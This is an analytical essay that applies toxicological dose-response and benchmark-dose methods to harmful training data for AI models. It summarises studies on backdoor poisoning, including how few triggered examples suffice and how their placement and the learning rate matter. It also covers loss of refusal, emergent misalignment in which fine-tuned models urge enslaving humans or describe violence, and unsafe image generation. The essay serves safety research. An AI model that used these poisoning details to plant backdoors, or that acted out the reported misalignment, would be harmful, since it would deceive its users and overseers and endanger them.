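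The number of harmful examples also mattered more than their percentage in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and 250 harmful documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A hundred documents were too few for any model.

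The mechanics of training help explain the result. With 32 examples per step, one harmful example supplies a thirty-second of the average gradient for its step, whatever the size of the file. Extra harmless examples make the run longer, but they don't weaken that step. In general,

harmful examples processed = harmful share × examples per step × steps.

With a fixed batch size, the number of harmful examples used in training is proportional to their percentage in the data multiplied by the number of training steps. This is analogous to the dose in Haber's rule, which is concentration multiplied by exposure time. A cap on the percentage does not limit the number of steps, so longer training can still increase the number of harmful examples.

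### Order and learning rate

The number of triggered examples predicts the attack's success well only when they are spread at random through the training file. Souly and colleagues also put all the triggered examples, with their matching refusals, at the beginning or the end. The attack mostly failed when they came at the beginning, because the harmless training that followed weakened the backdoor. After about 100,000 clean examples the success rate was close to zero, so further training can undo some kinds of damage.

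Placing 100 or more triggered examples at the end of the file worked well, but 20 were not enough. A model that first trained on 1,000 harmless examples instead of 10,000 needed fewer triggered examples. Harmless training seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn, though the team had no good explanation why. Placing the triggered examples last also failed when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, because the training steps were tiny by the time the model reached them.

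The team needed fewer examples at higher learning rates. In the German test with files of 1,000 examples, cutting OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of triggered examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. As an illustration, the toxic-load formula, Cⁿ × t = k, can describe this trade-off, with the learning rate as C and the number of triggered examples as t. Then 16ⁿ = 90/20, so n is about 0.5. The Alpaca runs gave an n of about 4 for Llama-2's loss of refusal. A provider therefore can't apply an exponent measured for one kind of harm to another.

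The number of training steps that include harmful examples may be a better measure than the number of examples. In further pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues packed triggered examples more densely into some batches, and the model then needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of steps that include such data, so several harmful examples in one step have less effect than the same number spread over several steps.

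### Why a backdoor may be a special case

A backdoored model can look safe on a standard test of harmful-response rate because the test prompts don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained one of their Llama models on 1,000 examples, 100 of which contained a trigger. The model then complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't.

In a backdoor experiment, harmless examples don't contain the trigger, so they never contradict what the model is learning to do when the trigger appears. General loss of refusal involves no trigger. Refusals in the training file would strengthen refusal, while ordinary instructions such as Alpaca's can weaken it, so the harmless examples could matter much more than they do for a backdoor.

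Even for backdoors, the number of harmful examples does not always determine the effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which diluting the backdoor examples with other data makes the backdoor stronger. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, never answered in German after training on those lists alone. When the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, Qwen3-8B answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from the model told to answer in German, and was zero when all or none did.

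Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast the added lists provide. In the original 5,000, the name always appears with the number task, so nothing in the data links the German trait to the name in particular. The added lists have the same task without the name or the trait, so the name distinguishes the lists that have the trait. When the team removed the names from all the lists, no model answered in German in any of nine settings. This strengthening depends on a trigger, so it gives no reason to expect harmless data to worsen a general loss of refusal in the same way.

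In other cases, dilution weakens the effect, which is the assumption behind capping the percentage of harmful examples. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of how a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated data. The trait almost stopped spreading when a quarter of the data came from a model without it.

Apparent protection can also depend on the test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flawed task leads to broad harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code mixed with harmless chat, without planting a trigger. Even when 90% of the file was insecure code, misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The picture changed when the team asked for answers in a code template like those in the training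 data:

| Insecure code in the file | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A small amount of harmless chat almost removed the misbehaviour from ordinary answers, but much heavier dilution removed little of it from answers in the code template. *ContextLift* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Mixing in general safety data reduced the share of misaligned answers to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but adding one sentence that hinted at the subject of the harmful training data raised it again to between 18.9% and 58.2%. A provider that tested only ordinary prompts would overestimate how much dilution helps.

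### Experiments without a planted trigger

Three other studies varied the amount of harmful data and measured general harmfulness. Bowen and colleagues mixed harmful questions and answers into passages from books. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about filtering training data, includes an experiment that mixed harmful answers with summaries of dialogues. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) report an earlier series in which they trained GPT-4o only on wrong answers to trivia questions.

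| Study | Dose | What varied | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 0 to 100 harmful examples in 5,000 (0% to 2%) | Number and percentage together | Harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, generally rose with the dose |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 to 900 harmful examples in 1,000 (10% to 90%) | Number and percentage together | Harmful-response rate of 95% to 99%, against 4% before |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | 10 to 1,000 wrong answers (always 100%) | Number only | Toxicity score, from 0 to 1, highest at 0.24 with 800 examples |

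Bowen and colleagues tested 24 open-weight models (*GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, their October 2024 summary, gives the count as 23). Larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour from the same file, although Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. A cap on the number or percentage of harmful examples might therefore be too loose for a larger model if it was based on a small one. The results can't show whether the number or the percentage matters, because every file held 5,000 examples and the two always rose together.

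Hu and colleagues' series has the same problem, and even its lowest dose was too high to be informative. With 100 harmful examples in 1,000, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 95% of the test requests, so higher doses could barely increase that rate. In toxicologists' terms, every dose was on the plateau of the dose–response curve. Any useful comparison would have to start well below 100 harmful examples.

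Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about dilution. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples and 1,000 dialogue summaries, and its harmful-response rate reached 99%. Qi and colleagues had trained the same model on 100 harmful examples alone and measured 80%. The two teams used different harmful data, training settings and tests, so the two rates aren't closely comparable. Still, diluting the harmful examples to about 9% of the data clearly didn't protect the model. The kind of harmful example mattered far more. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mix but took the 100 harmful examples from a milder collection, the rate was only 16%.

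Vaugrante and colleagues came closest to testing the number by itself, because their files contained no harmless data. If only the percentage mattered, a file of 10 wrong answers would do as much harm as a file of 800. They chose 800 for their later experiments because it gave the highest toxicity, which suggests that the number mattered. Qi and colleagues' results also suggest this, since fifty purely harmful examples did more damage to Llama-2 than ten. Neither series of experiments kept the number fixed while lowering the percentage.

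### How to separate the two hypotheses

Number and percentage may both matter, in files of different lengths. Suppose that each harmful example adds an amount of damage a, and that each later example removes a small fraction λ of the damage so far. If h harmful examples are spread at random through a file of n, the expected damage D after one pass is about

D = a × h × (1 − e^(−λn)) / (λn).

In a short file, where λn is much smaller than 1, the damage is close to a × h, so it depends on the number of harmful examples. In a long file, where λn is much larger than 1, the damage is close to (a/λ) × (h/n), so it depends on their percentage. For a file of a given length, which case applies depends on how fast harmless training repairs the damage.

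Backdoors provide a rough check on this illustrative model. If 100,000 clean examples remove 95% of the damage, in line with the near-total loss that Souly and colleagues saw, then λn is about 3 for a file of that size. The model predicts that a file of 100,000 examples needs about three times as many triggered examples as a file of 1,000, whereas the fitted formula for Llama gives only about a fifth more. The model therefore overstates how much dilution weakens a backdoor when triggered examples recur throughout the file. The value of λ for general loss of refusal could be quite different.

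Repeating Souly and colleagues' grid without a trigger would be the most direct test. Three files would be enough to start:

- 10 harmful examples in 1,000, or 1%
- 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%
- 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%

Three fine-tuning files can test whether the number or the percentage of harmful examples matters. The first two contain ten harmful examples each, but the second has more harmless examples, so its percentage of harmful ones is lower. The third has more harmful examples than the first, at the same percentage. If the number matters, the first two files will do equal harm and the third will do more. If the percentage matters, the first and third will do equal harm and the second will do less. The harmful data would have to be mild enough that ten examples caused a moderate loss of safety behaviour, because a loss near zero or near 100% would hide the difference between files.

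Experimenters would also need a control file of each size with no harmful examples. A pass through 100,000 examples takes a hundred times as many steps as a pass through 1,000, and ordinary data can weaken refusal on its own. OpenAI's tests blocked one of Bowen and colleagues' GPT-4o mini models after it had trained only on passages from books. Subtracting the control result would give the harm added by the harmful examples. Repeating the grid with some refusals among the harmless data would show whether dilution works only when the added data train the model to refuse.

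If the number of harmful examples matters rather than the percentage, a 1% cap would protect large files much less well than small ones. On Souly and colleagues' formula for Llama, a file that just met the cap would have a 19% attack success rate at 1,000 examples and an 86% rate at 100,000. Allowing at most ten harmful examples would keep the rate at or below 19% in both files, but this limit would be hard to enforce because filters make mistakes. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples would flag about 1,000 in an honest customer's file of 100,000. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept its screening threshold loose to avoid such false alarms. To enforce a limit of ten, a provider would need a filter that wrongly flagged fewer than ten examples in 100,000.

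## Estimating a benchmark dose from image models trained on unsafe pictures

Most experiments so far can't give a reliable benchmark dose, because even their lowest doses did a lot of harm. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested lower doses on text-to-image models and fitted a curve to the results. The dose was the percentage of unsafe pictures in the pretraining data, so the results can't be used to set a limit on fine-tuning. But they make a good worked example, because the team published every rate and the curve's formula.

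### Seven training sets

The team collected 7.94 million computer-generated pictures with captions. LlavaGuard, a classifier for unsafe images, flagged 96,000 of them (1.21%) in categories such as violence, nudity and weapons. The team built seven training sets from these pictures and trained a new model on each for 100,000 steps, with 256 pictures per step. To raise the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6% in full-size sets, they repeated some of the unsafe pictures.

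Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 from prompts chosen to bring out unsafe content and 1,000 from harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe. The last column gives this percentage after the team fine-tuned each model on safe pictures.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe output | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
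| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| About 8 million | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| About 9 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 33.1% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 30.2% |

The percentage of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures gave a rate of 20.6% in the set of 8 million and 26.2% in the set of 1 million. But all the runs had the same number of steps, so the model trained on the smaller set saw each unsafe picture about eight times as often. To test whether this greater exposure explained the higher rate, the team trained another model on data with 0.6% unsafe pictures for 200,000 steps. Its rate was 18.4% halfway through and 18.8% at the end, although it had seen twice as many unsafe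 pictures by then. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more than the percentage.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

The team fine-tuned the models on Alchemist, a collection of about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four of their classifiers labelled safe. The unsafe rate rose in all seven models, by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points. In the model trained without unsafe pictures, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost the rate of the model whose pretraining data was 5% unsafe.

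These models had no refusal training. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, which would raise the measured rate regardless of what the fine-tuning pictures showed. This is different from a language model that stops refusing, but a provider would face a similar problem because checking the customer's data would not have prevented the rise.

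The experiment provides little evidence about how the rise depends on the amount of fine-tuning, because all seven models received 20,000 steps, or roughly 1,600 passes through the collection. In a later comparison, the team fine-tuned the 0% model for only 1,000 steps, and its rate rose by the same 8.7 points. Most of the damage had probably happened by step 1,000, so finding a benchmark dose for fine-tuning would require tests well before that.

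### The fitted curve

For the pretraining dose, Friedrich and colleagues fitted a Hill curve, which pharmacologists often use for effects that level off:

q(p) = q₀ + Δq × pⁿ / (EC₅₀ⁿ + pⁿ)

Here p is the percentage of unsafe training pictures and q(p) is the percentage of unsafe output.

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Baseline, the unsafe rate at zero dose | 16.6% |
| Δq | The most that unsafe training pictures can add | 10.6 points |
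| EC₅₀ | Half-effect dose, at which the curve has risen by half of Δq | 1.2% |
| n | Steepness | 1.16 |

The ceiling is 27.2%, which is the baseline plus the maximum rise. The steepness n controls the curve's shape at low doses. If n is above 1, the curve starts flat and then bends upwards. If n is 1, it climbs fastest at the start and slows steadily. If n is below 1, its slope at zero dose is infinite.

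The curve accounts for 94% of the variation in the seven rates, compared with 70% for a straight line. This is weak evidence for the curve's shape, because the seven training sets contain only four different doses, and a curve with four adjustable parameters can pass very close to four points. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the three models at the 1.21% dose, whose rates differ because their training sets differ in size.

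The team also used the model trained on 1 million pictures, 9.6% of them unsafe, to check the curve, because they trained that model last. The curve gave a rate of 26.3%, and the measured rate was close. But an earlier model had already supplied a result at 9.6%, so the check tested the effect of dataset size and not the shape of the curve.

### From the curve to a benchmark dose

Assessors first have to decide how to express a rise in harm when some harm occurs at zero dose. The simplest measure, called additional risk, is the rate at the dose minus the baseline rate. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, which sets out EFSA's method, prefer extra risk:

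extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

P(d) is the probability of harm at dose d, and P(0) is that probability at zero dose. Dividing by 1 − P(0) restricts the comparison to cases that were safe at zero dose. These made up 83.4% of the output, so an extra risk of 5% means the probability of harm rises by 0.05 × 83.4, or about 4.2 percentage points.

Assessors state the benchmark response as an extra risk. If A is the corresponding rise in percentage points, solving the Hill curve for the dose gives

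benchmark dose = EC₅₀ × (A / (Δq − A))^(1/n)

The results below are illustrative calculations from the published parameters:

| Benchmark response | Rise needed | Unsafe rate reached | Benchmark dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 points | 20.8% | 0.83% unsafe pictures |
| 10% | 8.3 points | 24.9% | 3.7% unsafe pictures |

The 5% response falls near the 1.21% training sets because half of the maximum rise has already happened at that dose. The 10% response is 79% of the maximum rise, so no dose on this curve could produce an extra risk of 13%.

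A benchmark response near the ceiling is a poor choice because the curve is almost flat there, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the dose. If the required rise were one point higher or lower, the benchmark dose for the 10% response would move to 6.7% or 2.4%. For the 5% response, it would move to 1.15% or 0.58%.

EFSA's default for yes-or-no outcomes is nevertheless 10%. More and colleagues explain that this is about the smallest increase most animal studies can detect, and they allow other values if assessors justify them. A test with 10,000 pictures can detect a much smaller increase, so the reason for the default doesn't apply here.

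### The lower bound

A benchmark dose is an estimate, so assessors normally base a limit on its lower bound, the BMDL. Below the BMDL for a 5% response, there is usually a 95% probability that the extra risk is less than 5%. The upper bound, or BMDU, shows how imprecise the estimate is. If the BMDU is more than 50 times the BMDL, EFSA advises assessors to consider another starting point for the limit.

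For AI models, much of the uncertainty comes from chance differences between training runs. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the 0% data and five on the 1.21% data, changing only the random seed. Each model generated five batches of pictures. The average rates at 0% ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, while those at 1.21% ranged only from 21.6% to 22.0%. The exact spread is uncertain because the first row and first column of each published grid of results contain identical figures, which looks like a copying error.

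Taken at face value, these results allow a rough estimate of the BMDL. The average rise between the two doses is 4.1 points, but with only five models at each dose, the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 6.5 points. If harm rises in a straight line between the doses, the benchmark dose for a 5% response is about 1.2% unsafe pictures. Using the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rise, 6.0 points, instead of the average gives a BMDL of about 0.8%. This illustrative figure allows for differences between runs but not for the possibility that the relationship is not linear.

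### Averaging several curves

Different curves can fit the same data and give different benchmark doses. The table compares three curves, again as an illustration. The second is a Hill curve fitted to only the four largest training sets, and the third is fitted to the same four sets with the ceiling fixed at 100%.

| Curve | Dose for 1% response | Dose for 5% response | Dose for 10% response |
|---|---|---|---|
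| Published Hill curve | 0.14% | 0.83% | 3.7% |
| Hill curve, four largest sets | 0.35% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Hill curve, ceiling of 100% | 0.04% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The estimated doses for a 5% response are fairly close to each other because there are measurements nearby. The estimates for a 1% response differ about eightfold because they depend on the shape of the curve in a range that none of the seven training sets covers.

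Model averaging is a way of including this uncertainty in the result. EFSA's method fits eight curves to yes-or-no data and combines their estimates:

combined distribution of the BMD = w₁ × distribution from curve 1 + … + w₈ × distribution from curve 8

Each weight w is the probability of its curve given the data. All eight curves normally start with equal weights, and those that fit better end up with more weight. The BMDL is the dose with 5% of the combined distribution below it. Averaging works only if at least one of the curves fits well.

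All eight of EFSA's curves approach 100% harm at very high doses, which could be a problem for AI models. The harm rate of these image models levels off near 27%, and the third curve in the table, one of EFSA's eight, misses two of the four measured rates by almost a percentage point. Anyone using the method on a model that keeps some of its safety behaviour would need to add curves that level off below 100%.

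EFSA recommended model averaging in 2017 and moved to Bayesian estimation in 2022. The older, frequentist method produces a confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times, a stated share of these intervals would contain the true dose. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, and updates it with the data. It can then give a probability that the true dose is below the BMDL. Priors can also include results from earlier studies, which would help a developer who tests one model after another.

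Other regulators have been slower to change. The Committee on Toxicity reports that the EPA still prefers to select one well-fitting curve case by case, partly because averages are harder to interpret. The committee recommends using benchmark doses alongside NOAELs for now, and warns against relying on software whose assumptions the user doesn't understand.

### The dispute between EFSA and RIVM

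RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, objected to EFSA's 2022 method. RIVM provides PROAST, the frequentist software that EFSA had used before. In June 2023 RIVM asked for a formal procedure on diverging scientific opinions, and the two organisations met that December. According to the minutes (EFSA, 2023), RIVM accepted Bayesian statistics in principle but had found that the new software sometimes gave very different BMDLs from the old.

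The disagreement that matters most for AI models is over a parameter of the curves that works like the steepness n. EFSA considers values below 1 unlikely because they make harm rise infinitely fast at zero dose, so its prior gives them a low probability. It argued that allowing such values freely, as PROAST does, often pushes the BMDL almost to zero. RIVM replied that toxicologists should compare doses by their ratio, so that going from 1 to 2 mg is equivalent to going from 10 to 20 mg. On that view, a value below 1 is not suspicious. RIVM also said that EFSA had not clearly explained where its prior came from.

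In the third curve above, n is about 0.5. A prior that favours values above 1 would make that curve rise more gently at first and raise the benchmark dose for a 1% response. There are no measurements in that range, so the estimate could depend largely on the prior.

RIVM also wanted every curve to use parameters with the same biological meaning, and it criticised EFSA for comparing dose groups in pairs to judge whether data were good enough. It opposed using a NOAEL when data were too poor for a BMDL, because a NOAEL from the same data would hide the uncertainty. EFSA answered that a more varied set of curves is more likely to include one close to the truth, that the paired comparisons serve only as a warning, and that it would use a NOAEL only in extreme cases. The meeting ended without agreement.

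Slob, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *The use of canonical dose-response models for benchmark dose analysis*, argued for a smaller family of curves with shared parameters. EFSA's working group replied that December in *Letter to the Editor* (Cortiñas Abrahantes, Solazzo and colleagues, 2025), rejecting the claim that measurements such as organ weights always follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed version of the bell curve. A standard test rejected that distribution for 22.6% of 3,755 sets of organ weights, against the 5% expected by chance. The choice of distribution matters for harmfulness scores on a continuous scale but does not arise for counts of harmful answers.

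*A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) tested the two programs on simulated data with a known true dose. Two of the four authors work for EFSA, and a third helped write its guidance. Each cell below gives the Bayesian result first and PROAST's second.

| Simulated study | BMDL below the true dose (target 95%) | BMDU less than 50 times BMDL |
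|---|---|---|
| Based on a study of bisphenol A | 90% / 96% | 83% / 3% |
| Lowest dose 26 times the true benchmark dose | 100% / 100% | 99% / 0% |
| Steep start, with a power of 0.4 | 77% / 73% | 99.7% / 99.7% |

Aerts and colleagues emphasise the first two rows of the last column, where the Bayesian estimates are far more precise. But in the bisphenol A simulation, the Bayesian BMDL was above the true dose in 10% of cases, twice the intended share. A BMDL that is too high matters more for safety than a wide interval does. When harm rose steeply from zero, both programs' BMDLs were too high in about a quarter of cases, even though their intervals looked narrow.

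PROAST did badly on a small real study with yes-or-no outcomes and only eight litters of rats per dose. Its BMDU was about 29,500 times its BMDL, compared with eight times for the Bayesian program. Evaluators of AI models can avoid this weakness by using more test requests, but a steep start to the dose–response curve would still be a problem for either program.

### Testing the title's claim

In *No Safe Dose*, the lowest dose above zero among the main training sets was 1.21%, and it raised the unsafe rate. This dose is therefore the LOAEL, and there is no NOAEL above zero. These results support a narrower conclusion than the title, which suggests that any amount of unsafe training data does harm.

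The extra model at 0.6% is the only evidence from below that dose. On 4,000 prompts, its rate was 18.4%, compared with 15.6% for a model trained with the same seed on no unsafe pictures. This rise of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 0.8 points from sampling alone. The three curves in the earlier table give rises of 3.3, 1.8 and 3.0 points at 0.6%, so we can't use this result to choose between them. It also comes from a single run, and 18.4% is within the range of rates for the five models trained on the 0% data.

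A threshold at 0.3%, with harm rising quickly above it, would fit the measurements about as well as a curve that climbs from zero. Distinguishing the two would require many repeated experiments at several doses between 0% and about 1%. At 0.1%, the steepest of the three curves gives a rise of 1.3 points, while a threshold at 0.3% gives none. If runs vary as much as the five at 0% did, it would take about 20 models at 0% and another 20 at 0.1% to make a 1.3-point rise twice its standard error.

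The estimate also depends on the prompts. On harmless prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe at every dose, with no clear trend, so by that measure the NOAEL is 9.6%, the highest dose tested. On the other prompts, the 16.6% rate at zero dose fell only to 13.6% when the team removed every training picture that any of four classifiers had flagged. The model therefore probably produced most of the remaining unsafe pictures by combining safe elements.

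### A design for a language-model study

A study of fine-tuning could avoid most of these problems, because a short fine-tuning run takes far less compute than pretraining. Experimenters would fix the dataset, training method, learning rate and batch size, and use the number of steps as the dose. Keeping the learning rate constant within each run would make a checkpoint at step 100 equivalent to a run that stops there.

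A small pilot run can show roughly where harm begins to rise. If the harmful-response rate rises by about 5 percentage points after 100 steps, suitable doses would be 0, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps. Four of these, including the original model at 0 steps, are below the expected benchmark dose and can show how the curve starts. The highest two or three are meant to show where the rate levels off. The Committee on Toxicity similarly recommends that animal studies use more dose levels instead of large groups at only a few.

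The number of runs matters more than the number of test requests once there are about 1,000 requests. If runs at the same dose have a standard deviation of s, and each of r runs answers a fresh sample of m requests, the standard error of the average rate P is

standard error = √(s²/r + P(1 − P)/(r × m))

For a harmful-response rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, about what Friedrich and colleagues found at 0%, this gives:

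| Runs per dose | Requests per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.0 point |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

Doubling the runs reduces the error by almost a third, while using ten times as many requests barely improves the estimate. Five runs per dose would be a reasonable minimum, with ten at the doses closest to the expected benchmark dose. Fraser and colleagues' five runs suggest a standard deviation nearer 4 points, in which case even ten runs would leave an error of about 1.3 points. The original model needs no repeated training, so a larger set of requests is enough to measure its rate precisely.

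Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so ten runs with eight checkpoints each provide only ten independent observations. EFSA's method has versions of its curves for grouped data, such as measurements of pups from the same litter.

The 1,000 harmful requests should include both plain ones and ones designed to get around refusals. The experimenters should report results for each type separately, because a benchmark dose estimated from the combined results depends partly on the proportion of each type. They should also test a few hundred harmless requests and have people label a sample of answers at every dose.

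Before seeing the results, the experimenters should choose the benchmark response and the curves, including some with a ceiling below 100% and one with a threshold. EFSA's curves can only rise, so if harm peaks and then declines, the experimenters should fit the rising part and report the decline separately. They should leave one dose, such as 50 steps, out of the fit and check whether the averaged curve matches the rate measured there. If it doesn't, or if the BMDU is more than 50 times the BMDL, they can train more copies of the model at doses in the gap.

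## Finding the last safe training step in thirteen models

Fine-tuning can make a model behave badly even if it still refuses harmful requests. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then claimed, in unrelated conversations, that humans should be enslaved. The usual measure, the harmful-response rate, can miss this behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), GPT-4o refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test after it was trained on insecure code, compared with 99.0% before.

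They wanted to know how long a model can train on such data before misalignment appears. They used GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained two copies of each open model with LoRA, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. Each copy made one pass through 5,400 examples, which took 43 steps at 128 examples per step. They repeated both runs with a second random seed for all but one model.

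The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Each model completed every sentence three times, and an AI judge scored its 720 answers from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The measure of harm is the gap between the average scores of the secure-code and insecure-code models. A model counted as misaligned if the gap was statistically significant, meaning that a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the two kinds of code had the same effect.

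Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest models, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with one seed, and the other seven never did.

### How much of the task came first

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during training. For each run that ended in misalignment, they found the latest checkpoint without a significant gap, which they called the safe step. They then measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by that point. They count 40 steps per run, and the examples column below is the step multiplied by 128.

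| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Examples processed | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |

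On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe step. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long, and recommend early stopping, or using a checkpoint from before the end of the run. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) similarly found that a constraint that prevented misalignment for one epoch failed when training continued.

Early stopping is meant to keep the flaw in the training data from spreading to everything else the model does. It doesn't remove the flaw, and a model that has learned 93% of this task writes insecure code nearly as readily as the fully trained one.

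### Why the safe step is a NOAEL

Toxicologists would call the last safe step a NOAEL, the highest tested dose with no significant harm. It therefore has a NOAEL's weaknesses, which are among the reasons regulators have moved towards benchmark doses.

A NOAEL can only be a dose that was tested. The paper gives the interval between checkpoints as five steps, but most of the safe steps it reports are multiples of four. If the checkpoints were four steps apart, DeepSeek-V3.1 became detectably misaligned between 1,024 and 1,536 examples, and the experiment can't show more precisely when.

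A NOAEL also leaves out the shape of the curve, so a list of safe steps doesn't show how much damage training well past them would do. That damage would be much greater for DeepSeek-V3.1, which ended its two runs with gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points, than for Qwen3-235B, which ended with gaps of 1.02 and 1.21.

Searching backwards from the last checkpoint makes the problem worse, because a single missed detection can move the safe step later. Suppose a model is misaligned at each of the four checkpoints before the last, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The latest miss then becomes the safe step, even if an earlier checkpoint was clearly misaligned. Considering only checkpoints below the LOAEL would avoid this.

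A step counts as safe if the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the secure-code model given the same amount of fine-tuning. Some models became less aligned after training on secure code too, so a model at its safe step may still be worse than it was before fine-tuning.

### Fewer answers, later safe steps

A small study is more likely to miss harm, so it tends to produce a higher NOAEL. A power calculation shows by how much. If each of two models gives n answers, the smallest gap that a test will detect 80% of the time is about

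gap = 2.8 × √(2/n),

measured in standard deviations of the scores. In fully trained GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein measured a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. As an illustration, suppose that the gap grows in a straight line from zero to 0.60 over 40 steps:

| Answers per model | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time | Step at which the gap reaches that size |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 240 | 0.26 | 17 |
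| 70 | 0.47 | 32 |

The harm is identical in every row, but a team that collected 70 answers could easily report a safe step three times as late as a team that collected 720. The lower bound on a benchmark dose falls when data are scarce, which is the safer direction.

This problem probably affected the real results. The pair excluded answers that consisted of code, and some models seem to have lost most of their answers this way. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run with seed 200, the final gap was 2.29 points, with a p-value of 0.010. Since scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, a p-value that high for a gap that large means that at least one of the two models had no more than about 70 scored answers. The safe step of 36 may therefore be late only because the test was weak. With the other seed, a gap of 1.34 points in the same model was not significant, while a gap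 of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B was.

Collecting more answers doesn't remove the differences between training runs. Qwen3-235B's safe step was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure-code model scored 0.33 points worse than the secure-code model with one seed and 0.37 points better with the other. The second gap was statistically significant, even though training on insecure code is unlikely to make a model safer. A test on 720 answers can show that two particular models differ, but it takes many runs to show that the training data caused the difference.

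### The choice of harm

Truthfulness declined at different points in training than alignment did. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave the models TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. Scores fell significantly in 13 runs and seven runs became misaligned, but only five runs showed both harms.

| Model and seed | Last safe step for alignment | Last safe step for truthfulness |
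|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 200 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 200 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, 200 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 200 | 28 | 32 |

Basing the limit on the earliest harm, as toxicologists do, would mean stopping DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's training at step 3, when it had learned only 5.9% of the task. Early stopping also failed in a run of Llama-3.1-70B, whose truthfulness declined before it had learned any of the task. In the other 11 runs, the models had learned an average of 99% of the task by the last safe step for truthfulness.

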